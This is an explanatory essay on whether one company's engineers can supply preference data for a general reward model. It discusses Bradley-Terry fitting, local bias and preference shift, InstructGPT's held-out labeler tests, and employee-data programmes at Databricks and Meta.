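# Can one organisation's engineers supply the preference data for a general reward model?

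## How a team's corrections become a reward model

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores another model's output, such as an answer, a summary or a piece of code. Developers train it on people's choices between outputs, so that the output people would prefer gets the higher score. They then use the scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce high-scoring outputs.

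A reward model's scores depend on whose choices it was trained on. Software engineers are the natural judges of code, and a company that builds coding tools already employs plenty of them. They accept, reject and rewrite model output all day as part of their jobs, and the company can log what they do. It is still unclear whether a reward model fitted to one such team's choices would serve people outside it, since the model might reproduce the team's habits as well as its skill.

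GitHub, which Microsoft owns, already does something close to this. In *Updates to GitHub Copilot interaction data usage policy* (2026), it reported that over the past year it had started training the models behind Copilot, its coding assistant, on interaction data from Microsoft employees, and that acceptance rates had risen. GitHub disclosed neither the training method nor whose acceptance rates it had measured, so this is weak evidence either way. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would mean training a reward model on the choices of one company's engineers and checking it against the choices of another's.

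### From choices to a trained policy

RLHF has three steps: collecting preferences, fitting a reward model to them, and training the language model against the reward model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to supply the preferences for OpenAI's InstructGPT. These contractors were the annotator pool, meaning all the people whose choices or corrections form the training data. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine outputs. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs, which consist of two outputs for the same prompt and a label for the one the person preferred. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs.

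The reward model begins as a language model. The OpenAI researchers removed the layer that produces words and trained the rest to put out a single number, the reward r. To connect rewards with choices they needed a formula for how likely a person is to pick one output over another, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

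The function σ turns any number into a probability. The difference between the two rewards is the log odds that a person chooses A. When the rewards are equal, the probability of choosing A is 50%. It rises to 73% when A's reward is higher by 1, and to 95% when it is higher by 3. Adding ten to every reward changes nothing, because only the difference matters.

Fitting the model means finding rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is

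loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

and training pushes down its average over all pairs. If the model gave 95% to the output that the person in fact chose, the pair costs 0.05. If it gave that output 5%, the pair costs 3.0. For a kind of pair that comes up again and again, the average is lowest when the model's probability equals the share of choices that went that way. The loss has no term for the reason behind a choice. An engineer who picks a function because it is right and one who picks it because it looks like the team's other code contribute exactly the same label.

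The recipe has changed little. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) still states reward learning in this form, and Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, used a Bradley-Terry loss with two added regularising terms to train code reward models on more than 350,000 code pairs. Paul and colleagues argue that code needs learned preferences because tests only work on self-contained, executable code, which is rare in practice, and mostly measure correctness rather than qualities such as readability. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, adds that code completion targets are often fragments that do not run, so developers must rely on proxies such as similarity to reference code, or on learned preferences.

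In the last step the language model under training, known as the policy, writes an output for each prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy towards outputs that score well. Ouyang and colleagues maximised the reward minus a penalty:

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y the output, π the policy, π₀ the same model before this step, and β sets how strict the penalty is. The penalty grows as the policy increasingly favours outputs that the original model would rarely have written. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used the same term in early work on language models, partly to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is still valid. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure serves the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly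 their labelers and researchers.

### An invented example: the logging library

Suppose a company has its own logging library, a package of functions that record what a program does while it runs. (The company and the numbers are made up.) Its engineers compare pairs of programs written for the same task. They choose the correct program 95% of the time when the two differ only in correctness, and the one that uses the in-house library 90% of the time when that is the only difference.

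The Bradley-Terry model turns these rates into rewards. Odds of 95 to 5 are 19 to 1, so correctness adds ln 19 = 2.94 to the reward. Odds of 90 to 10 are 9 to 1, so using the library adds ln 9 = 2.20. When correct code without the library is compared with faulty code that uses it, the rewards differ by ln(19/9) = 0.75. The model therefore predicts that the correct code will be chosen only 68% of the time. A competent engineer at another firm, who has no use for the library, would choose the correct code at least 95% of the time.

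The 68% assumes that the rewards for correctness and for using the library simply add up. The home engineers never compared correct code without the library with faulty code that used it. If asked, they might well have said that correctness comes first. A flexible reward model could learn this from enough such comparisons, but without them it has to extrapolate. The margin is also smaller than it looks. If the engineers had chosen the library more than 95% of the time, the model would have scored faulty code with the library above correct code without it.

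Inside the company, reviewers are right to insist that code log through the shared library, because this makes it easier to monitor. The preference becomes a local bias when the reward model is used outside the company. A local bias is a regularity in one team's choices that competent people outside the team would not endorse for the same task. *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) describes the learned reward as the sum of a shared reward and a drift that comes from a limited, implicitly biased dataset. In the example, the shared part is 2.94 and the drift is 2.20, but we know this only because the example stipulates it. A real dataset labels people's choices but not which part of the sum produced them.

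### What each kind of feedback records

In the example, the engineers compared two programs directly. Most of the data a company can log doesn't come as comparisons, so developers have to convert it into pairs before they can fit a reward model.

An explicit choice needs no conversion, but it takes developers a lot of time. For *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had 18 developers judge code for a benchmark, and each task took a developer 7.8 minutes on average. To measure developers' own preferences, they took 309 programming problems, asked three people which of two solutions they would use, and let them skip ties. This left 145 pairs on which the annotators did not conflict. The resulting labels are clean, but they leave out the cases where competent developers disagree. They also don't show how strongly someone preferred the winner, or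 why.

A correction is a person's edit of a model's output, which developers read as a preference for the edited version over the original. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that a person wrote one of the two outputs in such a pair, whereas normally the model writes both. They show that the Bradley-Terry formula still holds when people turn output y into y′ more often than the reverse, by the same factor as the best possible policy would produce y′ more often than y. Engineers who keep swapping in their in-house library and never swap it out could meet that condition, but the "best possible" policy would then be the best one for those engineers.

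People also stop editing when the result is good enough. Misra and colleagues modelled this with simulated users, played by a language model, some of whom acted on all their preferences at every edit and others on only a few. On a summarisation task they measured how much editing the trained model's outputs still needed, on a scale where the untrained model scored about 0.95. With thorough editors, training the model to imitate the edited text brought the figure down to 0.54, while training on the edits as preferences made things worse, at 1.08. With partial editors the order flipped: imitation barely helped (0.93), and preferences did somewhat better (0.83). So reading an edit as a preference is the safer choice when edits are incomplete, and a poor one in at least some cases when they are not. (The preference method here trained the policy directly on the pairs, with no separate reward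 model.)

An edit records no preference about the text the editor left unchanged. In an example from *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025), a model wrongly drafts a summary as questions and answers for a user who wants a style for young children. The user's edit fixes the style but keeps the question-and-answer format, which the user never wanted and does not use when writing from scratch. Both versions have the format, so the resulting pair contains no evidence against it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes the underlying difference between a comparison, where the options are explicit, and a correction, which is a choice from an implicit set of all the changes the person could have made, a set that nobody logs.

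Rejected code suggestions are the most plentiful signal and probably the hardest to interpret. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) used two weeks of Copilot logs from 535 people at Microsoft and treated an acceptance as a preference for the suggestion over no suggestion. By the same logic, a rejection is a preference for no suggestion. It doesn't show what the programmer wanted instead, and *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) notes that a programmer may reject a good suggestion because they didn't want one at that moment. The programmer's state of mind matters a good deal. In a smaller dataset, Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers look back and label what they had been doing when each suggestion appeared. Adding those labels to a model that predicted acceptance raised its accuracy from 61.9% to 83.6%.

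Acceptance also favours short suggestions, because the first line of a solution is more likely to be right than the whole solution. Mozannar and colleagues took correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cut each one off at every possible length, and ranked the pieces with a model that predicts acceptance. When the prompt already contained at least one line of the solution, the top-ranked piece ended within the first fifth of the solution for over 60 problems, and for at least 40 it was just the first token (a word or part of one). Some of this could be an artefact of the training data, which contained only Copilot's suggestions, and those may already have been short.

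Code review gives the richest record of corrections. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) divides a round of review into the submitted code, the reviewer's comment and the revised code. The revision is better than the submission, and the comment gives some indication of why, though it may be slight. One of the paper's examples calls a function "unnecessarily complex and not well-written" without saying how to fix it. Developers can also score the comment itself, as *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (2025) does by checking whether someone resolved it or changed the lines it referred to. Either way, the label shows that the author complied, but an author may comply with a senior colleague without agreeing.

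### Where local bias comes from

House conventions, such as the choice of logging library, are an obvious source of team-specific corrections, and review data suggest that they matter. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, collected developers' replies to CodeRabbit, an automated reviewer, in 239 open-source projects. Developers replied to only about 9% of its comments and rejected 56.3% of those they answered. Among answered comments about maintainability, they rejected 25.1% as invalid and 31.6% because they conflicted with the developers' coding practices. A log that stores only "rejected" doesn't distinguish between these reasons. Rejections based on coding practices can't simply be discarded, because some of those practices are surely ones that any good engineer would share.

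The mix of tasks can bias a reward model even if every judgement is sound. The model is fitted to comparisons between outputs, so a reward has meaning only relative to the other outputs in the data. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that a reward model therefore depends on the distribution of responses it was trained on. If a team spends its days on payment services, where a missed error check costs money, the model may learn that more error checking is always better, even in a ten-line script for a single chart, where it mostly gets in the way.

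Background and seniority matter as well. Two thirds of the developers Liu and colleagues recruited had computer science degrees, and 95% had more than two years of programming experience. Developers like these may dislike explanatory comments that a beginner needs. Outside code, Ziegler and colleagues measured how much labels depend on who gives them. When choosing among four texts, where guessing would give 25% agreement, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with their hired labelers only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. Careless labeling may explain part of the gap, though the labelers had written instructions and about 100 worked examples.

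The way the company captures feedback also affects the data. Ziegler and colleagues told labelers on a summarisation task to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Some labelers apparently checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy, and the trained policies became "smart copiers", the researchers' term for policies that lifted whole sentences from the source. Feedback can also reflect timing and tools. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions followed longer pauses since the previous suggestion and came from older versions of the editor.

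These sources are easy to confuse. If the company's editor inserted the logging library automatically whenever someone saved a file, every correction would contain it, including those by engineers who don't care which library they use. The data would then appear to show a strong preference, when the cause was a tool setting. Detecting this would only be possible with the labels' provenance, which is the record of who produced each one, where, when, with which tools and under which instructions.

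### Covariate shift and preference shift

A reward model can fail outside its home team in two ways that call for different remedies.

Under covariate shift, the tasks or outputs that the model has to score differ from those in its training data. Suppose the team writes web services in Python, and a user elsewhere wants C code for a device with very little memory. The team's engineers might judge that code just as the user would, but they never had to, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Paul and colleagues found something similar when they tested existing reward models on code. Most did markedly worse on fixes from real commits than on the programming-contest problems that dominate the usual datasets. Training the policy can itself cause covariate shift, as Ziegler and colleagues warned, because it moves the policy's outputs away from the ones people labelled.

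Preference shift means that people outside the pool would choose differently between the same two outputs. For example, 90% of the home team choose a correct program that uses the in-house library over a correct one that doesn't. Nearly all engineers elsewhere will choose the second program, because they cannot install the library and the first does not run without it.

More data from the same team can fix covariate shift if the new data cover the missing tasks, but not preference shift. Another hundred thousand pairs from the same engineers would only make the estimate of 2.20 more precise. Usage of these terms varies, and *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) describes a shift in "preference domain" when prompts, response styles or dataset artefacts change, which is largely covariate shift in the sense above.

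### What "general" could mean

The size of either shift depends on whom the reward model is for. In the narrowest sense, "general" covers other engineers doing similar work at other companies. They share most of the tasks and presumably most of the standards of correctness, so the main concern is differing conventions. A wider sense includes other kinds of work, such as contracts or lesson plans, where engineers have no special skill to pass on and the training data may contain no examples. The widest sense covers all users of a general assistant, many of whom cannot read code and want a program that works the first time. Representativeness is how well the pool's people, tasks and judgements match those of the population the model is meant to serve. The same data can be a good match in the narrowest sense and a very poor one in the widest.

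Misra and colleagues say that edits from an arbitrary set of people call for learning general preferences, while edits from one person or a particular group call for personalisation. One company's engineers are a particular group, so their edits fall under personalisation. Misra and colleagues also tested their trained models on a different simulated user and found that the main trends held, but they gave that user the same written preferences as the first. The test therefore covers only a new editor with the same preferences, and engineers at another company may have different ones.

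## The case that a small, trained group is enough

People who think one team could supply the labels usually start by claiming that competent people mostly agree about quality. Nearly everyone wants an answer that follows the instruction and gets its facts right, and nearly every engineer wants a program that runs. On this view, the main problem with preference data is error, as when labelers misread the task, skim the longer answer or click on whatever comes first. An organisation can reduce error by choosing its labelers, training them and answering their questions, which is all much easier with 40 people than with 10,000.

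One careful labeler can do the work of many careless ones. As an invented example, suppose one output in each pair really is better, and a careful labeler picks it 90% of the time while a careless one picks it 60% of the time. If the careless labelers err independently, a majority vote needs about 40 of them to be right as often as the careful one. Careful labels are then the better buy unless they cost about 40 times as much.

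People also differ in taste, and here it might seem that only a large pool will do. Take some feature of an output, such as how many explanatory comments a program has, and suppose a developer wants to know how much reward the average user would give it. With n labelers who each judge m pairs, the expected squared error of the estimate is roughly

b² + τ²/n + s²/(nm)

Here s is the noise in a single label, τ is the spread of tastes within the group the labelers come from, and b is the gap between that group's average taste and the average user's. Training lowers s, and probably τ as well. Extra labelers shrink the second and third terms, but the returns diminish quickly. If τ is 1 and b is zero, differences in taste among 40 labelers leave a typical error of 1/√40, or 0.16, which is enough to turn an even choice into a 54% one. With 1,000 labelers it would be 51%, an improvement few developers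 would pay 25 times as much for.

So the argument can hold even if people disagree, but it requires b to be small, meaning that the group's average taste is close to that of the people who will use the model.

### Testing InstructGPT on new labelers

The best-known evidence for this view comes from OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, in which Ouyang and colleagues came close to the ideal of a small, careful group. They chose about 40 contractors with the help of a screening test, which measured how well people handled sensitive prompts and how often they agreed with the researchers. They gave the contractors detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. They kept the team small because it is easier to stay in close contact with a few people who do the job full time. To save money, they had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each.

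The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3, a model of the same size without this training, 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. But their own preferences had trained these models, so they could have preferred them only because the models had learned their particular tastes.

The InstructGPT researchers hired a second set of labelers who produced none of the training data. These held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers did. They also agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the training labelers. Researchers on an earlier OpenAI summarisation project agreed with one another 73% of the time.

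The held-out group agreed more even though its members had not taken the screening test, which is a little awkward for the argument. Perhaps they judged easier pairs. Taken at face value, the result supports the claim that people share a standard of quality, but it gives no evidence that screening makes labelers more consistent.

The researchers also split their labelers into five groups, trained a reward model on the choices of four, and measured how well it predicted the choices of the fifth. They held out each group in turn and used three random seeds. On average, the reward models predicted 69.6% of the held-out group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the labelers whose choices they had learned from.

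The drop is small. Guessing would score 50%, so the reward models kept seven eighths of their advantage over guessing when they predicted new people's choices. The 72.4% is also better than it sounds, because no model can predict every choice of people who disagree with one another. If all pairs were equally contentious, an agreement rate of 72.6% would mean that each labeler sided with the majority about 84% of the time, and a perfect model would score the same. If labelers were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, a perfect model would score only 72.6%. The highest achievable score is presumably between these two figures.

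The new labelers weren't very different from the old ones, though. OpenAI found the held-out labelers through the same vendors, Upwork and Scale AI, and the five groups all came from its own labelers. The tests suggest that τ is modest, but they can't measure b, because a bias that everyone in the pool shares helps a reward model predict the held-out group's preferences as much as the other groups'.

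InstructGPT seems to have had at least one such bias. It tended to hedge, sometimes telling users that a simple question had no single answer when it clearly did. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, and the reward model had learned to favor hedging. If all five groups worked under those instructions, splitting the labelers could not have revealed the problem.

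The InstructGPT paper also has weaker evidence that a shared standard carries over to new tasks. Code made up a tiny part of the training data, and the researchers generally told labelers to skip tasks they lacked the expertise to judge. InstructGPT could still answer questions about code, with less careful prompting than GPT-3 needed. The researchers thought the model might have learned something general about following instructions, but they showed only a few examples, with hand-picked prompts, and didn't measure the effect. This evidence also concerns the trained policy, which already knew a good deal about code from its original training, so it doesn't show that the reward model could tell good code from bad.

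### Whom InstructGPT was aligned to

Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that their labelers represented everyone. When they discussed whom they were aligning the model to, they named the labelers first, who were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They added that the labelers' choices depended on the instructions, on being paid, and on who gave the instructions.

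The researchers also counted their own influence. They wrote the instructions and settled the edge cases, so the model reflected their preferences and, indirectly, OpenAI's. Customers influenced the model too, because their prompts determined most of the tasks that the labelers judged. Those customers did not represent users as a whole. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, which biased the group towards the company's networks.

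The researchers said they aimed to show that the method can align a model to a particular reference group for a particular application. They said they were not claiming that researchers, hired labelers or customers were the right source of preferences. They also thought it impossible to align one system to everyone's preferences at once, and suggested models that different groups could adapt to their own preferences.

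The InstructGPT result is therefore good evidence that a company can train a useful model on the judgements of about 40 people, but much weaker evidence that 40 engineers from one company would be enough. OpenAI picked its contractors partly for their sensitivity to the preferences of different groups, and asked them to work out what the customer wanted. Engineers who correct code at work are trying to finish their own company's software. They also share a codebase, tools and reviewers, which probably makes b larger than it was for the contractors, even if τ is smaller.

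### Small, curated datasets

Ouyang and colleagues also trained versions of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large compilations of public language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Both versions did slightly worse than a model trained only on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, many of which the contractors wrote. The full InstructGPT won 78% of comparisons against the FLAN model and 79% against the T0 model.

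Care may not be the main reason the small dataset won. The researchers pointed to the mix of tasks. The public datasets lean towards classification and short questions, which made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while 57% was open-ended writing and brainstorming. The small dataset was tested on the same kind of prompts it was trained on. Corrections from a company's engineers should therefore be very efficient training data for work like their own, but this result doesn't show that they would be as useful for other work.

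Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the case for small datasets famous with *LIMA*. They trained a language model on 1,000 curated examples, without a reward model, and people rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

For reward models, the clearest example is *HelpSteer2-Preference* by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA. They collected about 7,000 preference pairs, whereas HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from Anthropic, has about 170,000. Several annotators judged each pair, said how strongly they preferred one response, and wrote down why. They trained their best reward model first on numerical ratings of the same kind of responses, and then on the preferences. It scored 94.1% on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and ranked first among more than 140 models in October 2024.

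This strongly supports the idea that a few thousand careful labels can beat a much larger number of noisier ones, but it is weaker evidence about who should do the labelling. RewardBench tests whether a model gives the higher score to the answer already labelled as better. That favours pairs with a fairly clear winner, where a team's habits matter least. NVIDIA also collected its 7,000 pairs through an outside vendor rather than from a small, close-knit team, and the annotators shared no codebase or house style.

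More recent work still emphasises quality, but on a larger scale. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), NVIDIA collected more than 40,000 pairs and used specialist annotators for areas such as code and science. Reward models trained on these pairs scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two harder tests, about ten points better than earlier reward models. This fits the idea that expertise helps, but NVIDIA also changed the amount of data and the range of tasks, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the specialists.

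In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people checked a limited set of preference pairs, and language models used those judgements as a guide for labelling and filtering the rest, which left 26 million pairs. Reward models trained on them, the largest with 8 billion parameters, led on seven benchmarks. The developers credited both the curation and the scale. If this approach holds up, a small group could in effect label millions of pairs, though any habits the group has would presumably spread through them too.

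The newest large effort for code, by Paul and colleagues, relied on volume. Nobody seems to have matched their dataset with a few thousand pairs labelled by a single engineering team.

### Databricks and Meta turned to their own staff

Two companies have publicly asked large numbers of employees to produce training data. Neither programme was designed to test whether employees can represent everyone, and both mainly collected demonstrations, examples of a person doing a task. A demonstration contains no rejected alternative, so it doesn't provide the comparison needed to fit a Bradley-Terry model.

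Databricks, a data software company, asked its own staff to write the training examples for Dolly 2.0, a language model it released for commercial use in April 2023. It did this because the first Dolly had learned from text generated by an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's terms restricted the use of such text to build competitors. More than 5,000 employees wrote about 15,000 prompts and responses, covering tasks such as brainstorming, summarisation and answering questions. The company told them not to use generative AI or copy from any website except Wikipedia.

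In the dataset card, which documents the data for other developers, Databricks warned that the subject matter and the annotators' demographics may reflect the makeup of its workforce, that some of the writers may not be native English speakers, and that the data may contain errors and biases from Wikipedia. Databricks didn't measure how much any of this affected the model. Dolly is a weak test of the small-group argument anyway, because its data came from 5,000 people writing about three examples each rather than from a small team doing the job full time.

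Meta's programme was much more intrusive. In April 2026 the company told employees about the Model Capability Initiative. According to TechRadar's *‘Simply by doing their daily work’*, it logged mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on the work computers of staff in the United States, and took occasional screenshots. An internal announcement quoted in Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) said that models were good at coding but still struggled with things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts.

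For that purpose, one company's staff may be a good sample. A dropdown menu works the same way for a Meta engineer as for anyone else, so local taste makes little difference. The recordings would also have captured which internal tools people used and the order in which they worked, which are less likely to generalise.

The programme didn't last long. Employees could not opt out at first, and more than 1,800 of them signed a petition against it. In June Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Then an engineer discovered that people across the company could see the collected data, including private conversations. Meta halted the programme, as Washenko (2026) reported on 22 June in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*. In mid-September it was still suspended but not cancelled, and Meta indicated that participation would be optional if it came back. It does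 not appear to have restarted.

It is unclear whether the data trained a model. NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*, drawing on reporting by Business Insider, gave two accounts from July. A Meta manager said that the company had not used the data to train its latest models, while Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, reportedly told staff that the data had been more useful than expected. Both could be true if Meta used the data only in experiments or for models it had yet to release. Meta has not explained the difference, and in late October Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) still did not say which account was right.

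A second Meta programme, a unit called Applied AI, is closer to preference data. Meta set it up in March 2026 with about 6,500 people and moved many engineers into it without giving them a choice. The Next Web's *‘It’s literally the gulag’* described the work as data labelling and RLHF, citing the newsletter writer Gergely Orosz. The Next Web estimated that 30% to 50% of engineers on core product, infrastructure and security teams were involved, while Orosz later wrote in *The Pulse* of 20% to 30% of engineers. Some of the work, and perhaps most of it, did not involve comparing outputs. The Free Press Journal, relaying a report by WIRED, described it as largely writing puzzles and coding problems to train and evaluate models.

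Mark Zuckerberg justified using Meta's own engineers with a version of the argument for skilled labelers. In a leaked recording from April, he said they had "significantly higher" intelligence than outside contractors. That may well be true, and it probably helps with writing hard coding problems. But labelers also need to take care, and people who were moved to the work against their will and call it "soul-crushing" may not. Meta seems to have recognised the problem, since The State of AI reported that the company later let employees choose whether to take part.

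Meta has published no comparison of its engineers' labels with anyone else's. Careful, skilled labelling would mainly reduce s in the formula, and having thousands of engineers would make τ²/n negligible. Neither would reduce b, the gap between what Meta's engineers prefer on average and what everyone else does.

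## The case that the team's biases come with its data

The argument for a small team depends on b being small, and the main objection is that the team's own data can't show whether it is. Careful engineers may well make fewer mistakes than a crowd would, but when they all make the same choice, the data doesn't show whether they share an insight or a habit.

### Two worlds, one dataset

Suppose each engineer judges an output by adding up two things: u, the quality that competent people anywhere would see in it, and b, whatever the company's habits add. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that an engineer picks A over B is

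P(A preferred to B) = σ([u(A) + b(A)] − [u(B) + b(B)])

Training fits the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. With enough data, it finds r = u + b, up to an added constant. The choice probabilities depend only on this sum, so we can move any amount from b to u without changing them.

The home engineers' choices gave the invented logging library a reward of 2.20. If the library is good, engineers everywhere would favour it just as strongly, and the 2.20 belongs to u. If only the home team likes it, the 2.20 belongs to b. The home engineers pick the program with the library 90% of the time in both cases, so the company logs the same dataset and trains the same reward model. In the first case that model also works for other companies, but in the second it steers their code towards a library they can't install.

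More labels from the same team would only make the estimate more precise. Its standard error is about 0.11 with 1,000 pairs that differ only in the library, and about 0.01 with 100,000.

Cross-validation inside the team has the same limitation as OpenAI's test on held-out labelers. The held-out engineers share the habit, so the reward model predicts 90% of their choices on these pairs in both scenarios.

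The labels don't contain knowledge about companies and packages. Someone reading the code might use that knowledge to guess, from the company's name in the package, that outsiders have no use for it.

Disagreements within the team can show how much more some engineers like the library than others, but not how much the team favours it on average. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, gave each annotator a separate bias towards some declared attribute of an output, such as its length or a signature. They proved that the votes determine the differences between annotators' biases but not the average bias. The proof requires a chain of shared comparisons linking all the annotators, with one output in each comparison having the attribute and the other lacking it.

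For example, suppose three engineers favour the library by 2.5, 2.2 and 1.9. The library might be worth 2.2 to any competent engineer, with these three deviating by 0.3, 0 and −0.3. Or it might be worth nothing, with the three engineers biased towards it by 2.5, 2.2 and 1.9. Both accounts fit every vote equally well, so the company can learn that one engineer is keener on the library than another, but not whether all three are too keen.

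If someone from another company judged the same pairs and was indifferent to the library, the votes would show a gap of about 2.2 between that person and the team, but they wouldn't show who was biased. We call the team's preference a local bias because we have decided that outsiders' judgement counts when the model is for outsiders. Ferrara and colleagues likewise call the choice of the missing constant a normative decision that the labels don't determine.

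A habit that raters share does more harm than carelessness. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that neural networks can often tolerate many random label errors with only a moderate loss in performance, whereas errors that all point one way survive standard training. It argues that a reward model will probably absorb biases caused by the state raters are in when they judge, if the raters share the same conditions. In its worked example, the bias raises the probability of choosing an output from 50% to 53%. That would add 0.12 to the fitted difference in reward, and collecting more labels from the same raters would not remove it.

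### When every fix also adds the library

In the example so far, the engineers compared some programs that differed only in whether they used the library. Logged corrections may not include any such pairs. An engineer fixing a missing error check will often also switch the file's logging to the library. If this happens every time, every pair compares a faulty program without the library to a correct one that uses it.

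The data then determine only the sum of the two rewards. If the engineers' preferences are as before, that sum is 2.94 + 2.20 = 5.14, and they prefer the corrected version 99.4% of the time. Any split of the 5.14 fits the logs perfectly, but different splits make very different predictions when a correct program without the library meets a faulty one with it:

| Reward for correctness | Reward for the library | Predicted share choosing the correct program |
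|---|---|---|
| 5.14 | 0 | 99.4% |
| 2.94 | 2.20 | 68% |
| 2.57 | 2.57 | 50% |
| 0 | 5.14 | 0.6% |

The split between correctness and the library depends on the training procedure, not on the engineers' choices. A simple model with one weight for each, both starting at zero, would update the two weights equally and end up in the third row. A neural network has to learn its own features, and an import line is much easier to detect than the absence of a bug, so the network would probably give the library more weight.

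This is slightly worse with real logs, because developers usually count every correction as a win for the edited version, so that version wins 100% of the time rather than 99.4%. No finite reward then fits best, so the size of the total depends on when training stops or how strongly the developer penalises large rewards.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, express the requirement in terms of causal inference. A reward model can learn the effect of each feature of a text only if every combination of the relevant features has some chance of appearing in the data. If two features always occur together, their effects can't be separated, and if they nearly always do, separating them takes a lot of data. For instance, if 2% of the corrections fixed a fault without changing the logging, 10,000 corrections would include only 200 that helped separate the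 two effects.

They also identify a problem with letting people judge answers to their own questions. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. A reward model trained on the experts' choices could learn to link the preference for jargon to niche topics rather than to experts. Engineers who correct code at work are in a similar position, because their company determines both which tasks they work on and what kind of results they prefer.

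The usual remedy for such biases is to record people's backgrounds and compare choices among people with the same background. This works only if each kind of person has some chance of seeing each kind of text. When all the data come from one company's engineers, the variable that matters most, their employer, never varies, so the data can't be adjusted for it.

### Would the simplest explanation do?

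When two explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this doesn't work in general for inferring what people want.

They imagined an observer who already knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. The observer explains this behaviour with a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. Their first result is that any reward function fits the behaviour if we choose the right planner. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. So the home engineers' behaviour is consistent with wanting only correct code and adding the library out of habit, with caring about the library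 for its own sake, and even with wanting faulty code but being extremely bad at getting it.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out useless ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. By this measure, one of the simplest explanations is that the person wants nothing and happens to behave this way. Another is that the person always wants to do exactly what they are doing, so they never make a mistake. And for any sensible explanation, there is another of about the same length in which the person wants the exact opposite and always chooses the worst way to get it.

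A sensible explanation is probably longer than the useless ones because it has to describe people's biases in detail. For instance, irrelevant numbers that people have just seen can affect how much they will pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally for this claim about length and state it as a conjecture. The proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

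The theorem doesn't apply directly to reward models. It concerns a person's behaviour over a series of actions and allows any planner, while the Bradley-Terry model allows only one, under which people usually pick the output with the higher reward and otherwise err at random. This rules out the possibility that an engineer secretly wants faulty code. But it also rules out the possibility that an engineer picks the library from habit, because under this planner people must want whatever they consistently choose. Bradley-Terry therefore avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by making an assumption that is false when engineers choose from habit, which is the case we are worried about.

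They conclude that an observer needs some assumptions about rationality that observation cannot supply, but they say this is "no reason for despair". People constantly judge one another to be irrational and often agree, so they must share assumptions of this kind. For example, an engineer at another organisation would probably recognise the logging library at a glance as a house convention.

### How far error can rise at another company

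None of this tells us how much damage a local bias would do. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on the error of any model that learns in one setting and works in another:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d₁(D_S, D_T) + min{E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T|}

Here h is the model, S is the source setting its training data came from, and T is the target setting where people use it. For a reward model, each input is a prompt with two outputs, and the model makes an error when it scores the wrong output higher.

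- ε_S(h) is the error at home. A company can measure this by testing the model on its own engineers.
- d₁(D_S, D_T) measures how much the inputs differ. It is twice the largest gap between the probabilities that the two settings give to any set of inputs, so it runs from 0 for identical tasks to 2 for tasks that never overlap. This is covariate shift.
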